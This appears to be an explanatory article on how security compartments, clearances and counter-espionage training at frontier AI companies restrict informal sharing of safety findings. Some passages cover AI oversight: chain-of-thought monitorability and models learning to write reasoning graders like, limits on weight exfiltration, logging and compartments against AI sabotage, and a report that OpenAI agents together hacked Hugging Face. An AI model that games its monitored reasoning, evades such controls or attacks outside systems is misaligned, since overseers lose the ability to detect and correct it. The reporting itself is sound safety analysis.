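# Security restrictions inside frontier AI companies and the informal sharing of safety knowledge

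## What AI companies keep secret, and how safety knowledge gets out informally

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Many of them began as research labs, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, recalls scientific cultures that prized openness and collaboration. The leading companies now fear foreign spies and each other, and since 2024 they have limited what each employee may know, secured their offices and warned staff about talking to strangers.

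The same measures also affect safety researchers outside the frontier developers, who study how AI systems fail and how to keep them under control. Some of what these researchers know about the newest models is unpublished and comes from friends inside the companies, over lunch, in comments on a draft or in private messages. A rule that keeps a training method from a spy may also keep a safety researcher from hearing that a safety technique has failed. It is unclear how much of this informal sharing has stopped, or whether a company could exempt safety findings from its rules without giving away the secrets those rules protect.

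### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to work. Anyone who copies the file of weights behind a ChatGPT model has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in its 2024 report on the subject that stealing the weights would give an attacker the most valuable part of a company's work.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a company designs and trains its models, from the architecture (the layout of the computation) down to small tricks. One example would be a new way of cleaning training data at very large scale. Such knowledge can save a lot of computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance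 about every eight months.

Business plans include release dates, prices, negotiations and executives' schedules. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters report that NDTV carried, a court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

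A safety finding is knowledge about how a model fails, how dangerous it is, how to test it or how to make it safer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported worries from more than two dozen sources. These worries count as safety findings because they concern the dangers of models that the public cannot yet use.

A company might want to protect more than these four things. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed training datasets and AI hardware, alongside models and algorithmic secrets, as things that Chinese companies might acquire through intrusion or insiders. But the four are enough to show the difficulty, which is that safety findings and algorithmic secrets overlap.

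Companies may have commercial reasons to keep safety research secret, because some of it also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, came partly out of safety research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of a secret worth stealing, because an adversary who had learned the technique before publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards both more usable and better aligned. This history weakens the case for expecting companies to guard safety work lightly, which a commenter made on Buck Shlegeris's LessWrong post *How useful is the information you get*. The commenter argued that methods for making models behave seem less commercially sensitive than methods for making them more capable, that the moral case for publishing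 them is stronger, and that safety researchers ought to have closer ties to outside organisations.

Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is a current example of the same overlap. OpenAI released a model of this type in late 2024, and other companies adopted the method because it made models better at mathematics and programming. It also let people read some of the reasoning behind a model's actions. Monitorability is the extent to which people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a 2025 paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that urged companies to preserve monitorability. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers later read such reasoning to investigate how hundreds of the company's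 agents had together hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer can lose monitorability by choosing an architecture in which the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or by rewarding the model for how its written reasoning looks, since the model may then learn to write what the graders like. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company does either. In November 2026 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a post titled "We don't understand whether GDM intentionally trains on CoT" (GDM is Google DeepMind, and CoT is chain of thought). The answer would be both a safety finding and information about how Google DeepMind trains its models.

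### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

Weights are easier to protect than most data because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about four hundred million times as much as a 2,500-byte page of notes. A thief working over the network has to move the whole terabyte out of the company. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore suggests capping the total amount of data that may leave the servers on which the model runs. Even an attacker in full control of those servers might then be unable to steal the weights. Customers would still get their answers, which are small, and employees would not have to say less to anyone. A thief could try to leak the file slowly under the cap, so the defence depends on how low the company can set it and how soon someone notices the leak.

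A person can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on twenty experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. Participants told them that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. The study's notes on what makes an insight communicable use a 30-minute call as the example. Some secrets are too long to share this way, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. However, the researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot count on its best ideas being hard to leak.

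Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued much the same in 2024. In the *Lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness, he complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that people gossiped at San Francisco parties. He still thought the secrets could be protected, because quantitative trading firms protect theirs, even though people at these firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage. He guessed that only dozens of people at an AI company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more need the general idea. The company could vet those dozens, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

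OpenAI has handled model weights and algorithmic secrets differently. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its main code repository could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Workplace chat also contains algorithmic secrets. In 2023 an intruder took details about GPT-4 and, according to OpenAI, reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

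It follows that a company which wants to protect ideas has to restrict people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger adversary:

- Level one is basic security hygiene.
- Level two adds informal need-to-know, the rule that a person gets a piece of information only if their own task requires it.
- Level three introduces formal compartments, bodies of information that only named people may see or discuss, each with its own non-disclosure agreement.
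- Level four has employees report relationships, submit publications for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel.
- Level five forbids remote work on the protected ideas and may include living quarters on site.

The paper recommends no particular level. Its twenty experts largely agreed that the strictest measures greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, but disagreed about when the protection is worth it. One was an expert in AI safety and one in AI research; most of the others came from security, so the panel was better placed to judge the threat than the loss to safety research.

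They also warn that researchers are vulnerable to requests framed as professional interest because they come from cultures that value openness, and that conferences give spies natural occasions to make such requests. This is awkward for safety researchers, because when a stranger asks why a certain training method failed, an employee may have no good way to tell whether the stranger is working for a foreign intelligence service or writing a paper on training failures.

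### What passes between staff and outside researchers

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, co-workers or partners in their own office or at a frontier developer, and that researchers and funders live and work in the same handful of buildings. Conversation is therefore the main way knowledge passes between people without publication or contract. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) says it drew on 17 interviews because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces.

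Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is outside the AI companies, writes in his post on inside information that he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. Employees do not learn everything about their own employer, because companies restrict some information internally, and they have to wait for news of competitors much as outsiders do. An outsider with friends at several companies may therefore know things that a given insider does not. Shlegeris adds that he is not very sure of his overall conclusion about how useful inside information is.

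From the inside there are the accounts that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two safety researchers then at OpenAI, gave to The Wall Street Journal. In the summer of 2026 staff at several companies were discussing models that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such a change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal of their own, and Balesni says he shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to talk to him. Korbak dealt with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal while Greenblatt was helping an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Here drafts, comments and messages went both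 ways, partly with permission and partly by habit. (OpenAI dismissed both men that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute.)

The habit of discussing safety with outsiders seems to have rested more on assumption than on any written rule. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, an outside researcher offers to advise staff on safety at their companies and mentions that talking to people outside the lab about safety is "presumably" normal. Some outsiders have a firmer basis for these conversations because they hold part of an employee's access, for example to a model's internals or its training data. *Let's have more partial insiders* calls them "partial insiders", but most outsiders in these conversations don't have that status.

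These channels carry several things that published papers tend to leave out, including failed methods. Researchers seldom write up a method that did not work, though knowing about it can save someone else months. Participants in the RAND study stressed the importance of knowing what does not work when they discussed algorithmic secrets. This makes failed methods awkward to exempt from secrecy, because information that helps an outside safety team avoid a dead end may also help a competitor.

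Company review further limits what gets published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said it affected which projects people started, since few want to spend months on work that may never be cleared. A former OpenAI researcher told the same outlet that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is right, review disproportionately holds back bad news, which is what safety researchers most need. These accounts are anonymous recollections from former staff, but they are consistent with what one would expect of a company protecting its reputation. *On closed-door AI safety research* also lists reputational advantage among the reasons a company might hoard safety work.

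Conversation also provides early warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the frontier. Greenblatt and Balesni were exchanging arguments about opaque models while companies could still decide against building them.

Outsiders also learn from conversation which problems matter in practice. A researcher choosing a project wants to know whether the companies have already solved the problem, or whether they still train models in the way that causes it. Without that knowledge, outsiders can repeat finished work or study a danger that now has a different source. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that published safety work may benefit every frontier developer, while unpublished work can still make the models of the company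 that did it safer. Informal talk gives some of the benefit of publication to people who happen to be in touch with company staff.

That last condition is a weakness. Rumour goes unchecked, and it reaches people with the right friends. An academic in Montreal or Boston may never have had access to it, and Transformer raises the concern that such a tightly knit community can mistake groupthink for truth. The case for protecting these channels also rests mostly on the testimony of people who use them, and nobody appears to have measured how much safety knowledge the channels carry.

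### How restrictions cut the flow

Restrictions reduce informal sharing because fewer insiders know a given finding, and those who do are less sure what they may say and risk more by talking.

Companies compartmentalize projects to limit how many people know about them, a practice OpenAI calls information tenting. If a failure turns up inside a restricted project, only people admitted to the project can mention it, and a safety researcher elsewhere in the company may know no more about it than one at another company.

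Employees who know about safety findings can be deterred from sharing them by uncertainty about what is allowed. A typical confidentiality clause covers any company information that is not generally known outside, which includes almost every unpublished safety result. Staff have therefore always had to judge what was harmless to share, and this is hard because safety findings overlap with algorithmic secrets. For example, if an employee tells a friend that a new model's reasoning has become difficult to read, that may be both a safety warning and a hint about the architecture. A careful employee who is unsure will say nothing. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors.

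Talking is riskier for employees who could lose their jobs over a conversation. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that, from what he hears, former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is in a dispute with OpenAI and is relaying what others told him, and OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. However, Curi found that top researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are scarce, and that the companies let them air their views freely on X. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still working there endorsed his concerns. But these people mostly shared opinions. When an employee says in public that development is moving too fast, outside researchers learn little about how a particular model fails.

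### An invented example

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. All the numbers in it are invented. An outside researcher has k contacts at a company. A share s of the staff know a certain finding, and a contact who knows it mentions it to the researcher with probability p. Any one contact then passes it on with probability sp and fails to with probability 1 − sp. If the contacts are independent of one another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − sp)^k, so the chance that the researcher hears of the finding is

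1 − (1 − sp)^k

If a researcher has ten contacts on the staff, half the staff know about a finding (s = 0.5), and each contact who knows has a one-in-five chance of mentioning it (p = 0.2), the researcher has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If the company puts the work in a compartment so that only 5% of staff know (s = 0.05), the chance falls to 10%. If half the staff still know but each contact who knows is half as likely to mention it (p = 0.1), the chance falls only to 40%. With both changes, it is 5%.

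Compartments do more damage than reticence in this example only because it cuts s by a factor of ten and p by a factor of two. The formula multiplies s and p, so a tenfold fall in willingness to talk would do just as much harm as a tenfold fall in the number who know. The researcher couldn't easily make up the loss by meeting more people, because with s at 0.05 and p at 0.2, getting back to 65% would take about 105 contacts.

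The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this. If one person on a team has not heard of a finding, their teammates probably have not either. In the extreme case, all ten contacts are on one team, and either all of them know the finding, with probability s, or none of them do. The formula becomes s × (1 − (1 − p)^k), so the chance can never exceed s, however many contacts the researcher has there.

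| Invented case | Ten independent contacts | Ten contacts in one team |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, p = 0.2 | 65% | 45% |
| s = 0.05, p = 0.2 | 10% | 4% |
| s = 0.5, p = 0.1 | 40% | 33% |
| s = 0.05, p = 0.1 | 5% | 3% |

Real cases probably lie between the columns. Compartments move them towards the right-hand one, because who knows something then depends on which project they work on. Two other factors work in the opposite direction. An outside safety researcher's friends are mostly in safety teams, so for a safety team's finding, the relevant s is higher than the share of all staff who know it. The formula also leaves out second-hand news, like the news Shlegeris gets from friends at competing companies.

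Contacts' willingness to talk is also correlated. A warning from the security department, or a colleague's dismissal, reaches every contact at the company in the same week and lowers p for all of them. Having friends in many teams doesn't protect against this, but having friends at several companies may.

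## Project compartments at OpenAI and clearance levels at Anthropic

In 2024, while OpenAI was building o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, the company told staff not to discuss it in open office space unless they were certain that the colleagues around them were on the project. The Financial Times reported the rule in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about compartments at the company comes from that one report and other outlets' retellings of it. Anthropic has published more about its own arrangements, which rank staff by clearance and assign permissions by role.

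### OpenAI's tents

Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), the most detailed of the retellings, reports that people on certain projects had to confirm that anyone they dealt with was in the same "tent", or project compartment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the tents separated code and data as well as conversations.

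Most confidentiality rules restrict what employees can tell outsiders. A tent restricts what employees can tell each other and makes silence the default within the office. As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer on Strawberry noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes failed to match its answers, and wanted a second opinion from a friend on another team. Under the tent's rule, the engineer would first have to find out whether the friend was inside the tent. If not, the engineer could try to get the friend admitted, or could describe the problem so vaguely that the advice would be of little use.

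One unnamed person complained to the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said OpenAI had since been giving more people access to only the things they needed. Both points rest on that single source. SiliconANGLE also reports that the tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. Managers had good reason to notice and fix those problems. They had less reason to notice when a safety researcher lacked access to a project, since that doesn't delay a product. None of the retellings mentions safety staff.

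OpenAI also put fingerprint readers on certain rooms in its San Francisco office and moved much of its proprietary technology onto computers with no link to outside networks. It adopted a "deny-by-default egress policy", which blocks internet connections unless someone has approved them. The purpose, according to Cryptopolitan, was to keep model weights from leaking. The company also vetted staff more closely. It hired Dane Stuckey from the data company Palantir as chief information security officer in October 2024, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined its board the same year. Of all OpenAI's measures, only tenting directly affects informal sharing, since the others don't stop employees from mentioning safety results in conversation.

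The retellings differ in some details. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* does not distinguish the offline computers from the blocked connections. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes electronic airlocks like those in industrial cleanrooms, which may be a misreading of "air-gapped", the usual word for an offline computer. The retellings agree on the main measures, but this is weak confirmation because they all rely on the same newspaper.

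OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular incident. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reprints an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs". OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* relays a more specific reason from a person close to the security team, who said an episode with the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

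### Whether DeepSeek explains the tents

DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, and OpenAI accused the company of distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model to give similar answers. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that OpenAI believes it has evidence of this, and that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". McKay adds that the charge is hard to prove because DeepSeek's finished model is public but its training data is not. DeepSeek had not commented when the reports appeared, so the distillation that supposedly prompted OpenAI's security restrictions is still only an allegation.

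The dates also suggest that tenting did not begin because of DeepSeek. OpenAI had a tent around Strawberry in 2024, before DeepSeek released its model. Cryptopolitan presents tenting as a result of the DeepSeek episode but gives Strawberry as an example, which is inconsistent. OODA Loop more plausibly reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and that DeepSeek sped this up. OpenAI's own statement is compatible with this account, since a company can accelerate a programme it began for other reasons.

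Tents are also a poor defence against distillation, because someone can distil a model with only a customer's access to it, without knowing anything that OpenAI's employees know. The table below rates three kinds of measure against three ways of losing an advantage. The ratings are inferences from how each measure works, as nobody has published tests of the measures.

| How the advantage is lost | Project compartments | Offline systems and blocked connections | Limits on the public product |
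|---|---|---|---|
| A rival trains on the model's answers | Little help | Little help | Main defence |
| A thief copies the weights over the network | Some help, if fewer accounts can reach them | Main defence | Little help |
| An employee talks, or leaves for a rival | Main defence | Little help | No help |

Compartments may help slightly against distillation by keeping the training method secret, since a rival who knew it could make better use of the model's answers. But the main defences have to be in the product. A company can limit how much each customer may ask, look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or show users less of the model's reasoning. OODA Loop says that OpenAI added unspecified measures against distillation. Some such measures could also hurt outside safety researchers, who use the public product and may want to read the same reasoning that a rival would want to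 copy.

The tents fit better with warnings that US officials gave technology start-ups in 2024, when they said China and other adversaries were trying harder to get the companies' data. The Decoder names such warnings among the things OpenAI was responding to, and they fit both the date of the tents and the method. Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may have feared Meta, which had been offering its developers signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Tents do limit what a departing employee can take, but Meta's hiring spree came in the weeks before the Financial Times report, so it cannot explain a practice from 2024. OpenAI has given only a general explanation, so any more specific motive is inferred from outside.

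### Anthropic's clearance levels

CNBC reported some of Anthropic's measures as new in March 2025 and then had to correct itself. The correction appears at the end of NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a copy of the CNBC story: the policies dated from the previous October. Anthropic had posted them on 15 October 2024 as plans for meeting its "ASL-3" standard, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models grow more capable. It called the descriptions non-binding, and said that many of the security measures were already in place without saying which. The ones that bear most on staff were:

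- several clearance levels, with company data classified to match
- permissions set role by role, which cover training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) as well as other sensitive data
- compartments by type of asset, so that one break-in or one disloyal employee exposes less
- education about insider risk, and a programme that encourages staff to report it
- regular sweeps of the offices for surveillance devices and intruders.

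The rules for model weights would be stricter. Employees would get only temporary access, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware security key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for thieves. Anthropic later confirmed to CNBC that it had set up an in-house security team and an executive council on risk, which were also on its list. Its current policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff, so the clearance levels exist too. Anthropic has not made public what staff at each level may see.

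Much of this resembles RAND's advice from the same year. In the newsletter announcing its 2024 report on model weights, RAND recommended that companies let fewer people access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes and have outside teams test their defences by attacking them. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identified 38 ways to attack and five levels of security. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. OpenAI's public statements had also begun with weights. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company said it was investing in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights.

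Rules that protect only the weights restrict informal sharing very little. Anthropic's plan went further by setting permissions for training techniques. RAND published its own advice on such secrets only in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made compartments the central principle for protecting ideas. They also allow a company to choose different levels for different assets, such as guarding its weights at the fourth of five levels and its ideas at the second, where need-to-know is still informal. So a company can follow RAND's 2024 advice closely without restricting most conversations.

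In March 2025, Anthropic changed which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state of moderate resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The policy's test for ASL-3 security was whether the company was highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. The test did not cover knowledge of training methods.

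Six weeks later Anthropic narrowed the standard, which from May 2025 no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state or under pressure from one. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. If that reasoning is right, it weakens the case for strict internal secrecy to prevent this catastrophe, but there are still commercial reasons for secrecy, as well as the aim of keeping training methods from a rival state.

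Anthropic has changed the policy several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July of that year, no longer lists fixed controls for future models. It recommends that every developer of the most dangerous models reach roughly RAND's fourth level of security against theft, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The company itself plans a central store of logs from all critical AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything". AI systems would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave.

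Unlike a compartment, such logging can leave a finding open to many people while recording who looked at it, so in principle a company could use it to relax need-to-know restrictions. It might also make staff more careful about what they write to one another. Anthropic has published no evidence on either effect.

### Shared code and break-ins

In November 2026, Reuters described a much more open OpenAI in a report that NDTV carried. Employees complained that people could read about projects unrelated to their own. Most of the company's code was in one shared repository, called a monorepo. The code's complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code. The company and one of the Reuters sources said it has since restricted access to sensitive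 work.

The two accounts may be compatible. The tents may have covered only the work that OpenAI keeps in separate repositories, or an employee whom colleagues could not tell about a project may still have been able to read about it in the code. The Reuters sources gave some support to the second explanation when they said that the visible projects included sensitive ones. They did not name the projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was in a tent.

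The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's Slack showed the risk of an open workplace. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April of that year but did not tell the public or the FBI, and that the hacker was not thought to be linked to a foreign government. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner to take a memo about espionage to the board. Compartments would have given the hacker less of value, most clearly in any channel open to the whole company.

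A more serious case came in July 2026. The security firm Hacktron AI says that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems that included the monorepo. Because the repository was shared, a few stolen accounts exposed much of the company's code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) also cites interviews with independent researchers who had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications, and who said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Some of them may be the Hacktron team, as the two descriptions overlap in time and in what the intruders could see.

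Anthropic faced a similar claim despite its clearance levels. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a milder description of the stolen data, which it said included some business contacts of customers and partners, and basic user account records. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters. If the claim is accurate, either sensitive details were in channels with too many members or the intruders had taken over an account with wide clearance. Choosing between these explanations would require more information from either company.

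In August 2026 OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes AI models that search the company's systems for ways in, including "excessive permissions". In early November OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". According to the announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, Cathedral Systems will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. OpenAI is also more than quadrupling its rewards for reporting critical weaknesses and offering up to $172,000 for exceptional finds. The announcement mentions no new tents or clearances.

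The search for excessive permissions may affect safety researchers more than the sprint does. Such a tool would probably infer what access people need from their jobs and what they have used lately. If a safety researcher keeps access to a dozen projects in case one of them goes wrong, the tool could easily flag that access as excessive. This is a guess about how OpenAI might apply the tool, and a sensible administrator could make an exception.

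The effort required may explain why OpenAI had both tents and an open repository. Splitting up a monorepo takes engineers away from other work, whereas a rule about conversation needs little more than an announcement. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI's research staff in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company in a hurry may therefore restrict conversation before it restricts access to files. That would be awkward for safety research, because a capable intruder could read the code while a friendly outsider's questions went unanswered. No source says that OpenAI planned it this way, but the evidence from 2024 to 2026 is consistent with it.

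### What safety staff can see

Safety work often requires comparing projects. If two teams independently change how they reward a model, and both models begin to hide their reasoning, someone who can see both projects has a chance of finding the common cause. A team that sees only its own project has just one odd result to work from. Investigators also need to trace an accident from one system to the next.

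Compartments reduce the number of comparisons a person can make between projects proportionally more than they reduce access. Someone admitted to n projects can compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. Cutting access from five projects to two, a 60% reduction, therefore cuts the number of pairs from ten to one, a 90% reduction. Colleagues in an open company could make up for this by pooling what they know, but a strict tent rule prevents that because each would first have to be admitted to the other's project.

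Another weakness of need-to-know access is that someone must recognize the need. An engineer who needs a piece of code to finish a task can ask for it, but a safety researcher may not know that a project exists, or that its training method has a flaw they have seen before, and so has no reason to ask for admission. Role-based permissions, as in Anthropic's plan, could handle this better than project-by-project admission if safety roles let people see many projects. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's safety roles do.

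For OpenAI, all of this is inference. There is evidence that tents made work between teams harder, but none that a safety researcher missed a danger because of one. In one case, wider access to information would not have helped, because executives already had the information and did not act on it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

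Compartments can also make AI systems safer. Anthropic's policy lists internal compartmentalization as a likely way to stop an AI model from sabotaging the company's work, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. An agent that can read and change everything is more dangerous than one confined to its task. This is a reason to limit what AI agents can access, but a company could do that without stopping its human safety staff from looking across projects. Under the policy, developers should also guard against malicious employees once AI can automate research, and that would have to involve limiting what people can access.

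Anthropic's Risk Reports provide the clearest documented case of safety information becoming compartmentalized. The company publishes one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it believes its models are and what it does about the danger. Until July 2026, it had to share the unredacted text with all regular-clearance staff. Now it must share that text with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. The redacted passages may therefore contain information that readers need to judge the risk.

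Two hundred people is still a large group for a company secret, and Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. But the policy does not say who the 200 should be or require that they include safety researchers. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version, but makes no such promise about the version for its own staff.

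The change also affects outsiders, because fewer of their contacts at Anthropic may have read the full report. In a hypothetical company of 4,000 people, 200 readers would be 5% of the staff, the same share as in the earlier made-up compartment example.

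## Counter-espionage training and limits on foreign staff

Besides limiting what colleagues may tell each other, OpenAI trains its staff to be careful with people outside the company. In one training scenario, a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. The spy, who also brings a child, returns regularly and mixes questions about the employee's work into small talk.

The Wall Street Journal described the training in October 2026, in an article that Mint carried. Most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Journal presents the playground story as a scenario and does not claim that it happened. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, a Chinese-language summary of a New York Post report, retells it as a real encounter but has no source for it other than the Journal.

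### What the companies tell staff

OpenAI warns employees that competitors and state-sponsored spies may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. Some training sessions include a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Foreign agents sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redheaded woman when he declined, and then a young man. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case the kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. It repeats these instructions often, partly on Slack.

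Anthropic and Google employees have received "similar warnings", but the Journal gives no details. World Journal reports two more measures at Anthropic. The table shows what the two outlets report for each company.

| Warning or instruction | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders may use money, eavesdropping or seduction | Yes | "Similar warnings" | "Similar warnings" |
| Company logos | Not outside the office | Almost no branded goods at all | Nothing reported |
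| Office badges | Nothing reported | Hide them when leaving the office | Nothing reported |
| Screen protectors and wiped whiteboards | Yes | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Playground and hotel-room stories | Yes | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

An employee who follows all of the reported advice can still meet an outside safety researcher and discuss anything their confidentiality agreement allows. Anthropic's near-ban applies to merchandise, not conversations, and neither outlet mentions a duty to tell the security team about new acquaintances, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place at the fourth of their five levels of protection. The advice does make meetings with outsiders less casual, because if employees stop discussing work in cafes, someone has to arrange a private room, whereas lunch at a coworking space needs no planning.

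In offering some of the training, young companies may simply be adopting the habits of older ones. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who had advised smaller companies, told Axios that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all".

The amount of spying is hard to estimate. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Journal that for every spy a company catches there are half a dozen more. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in protest, has said he is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. Watt has a commercial interest in the threat, and neither man's estimate comes with evidence that an outsider could check.

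### Two engineers in court

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year. The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. Prosecutors say that while he was in China promoting it, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

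In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. His lawyers asked for an acquittal, and on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the seven for trade secrets, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

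On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. The defence had wanted three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

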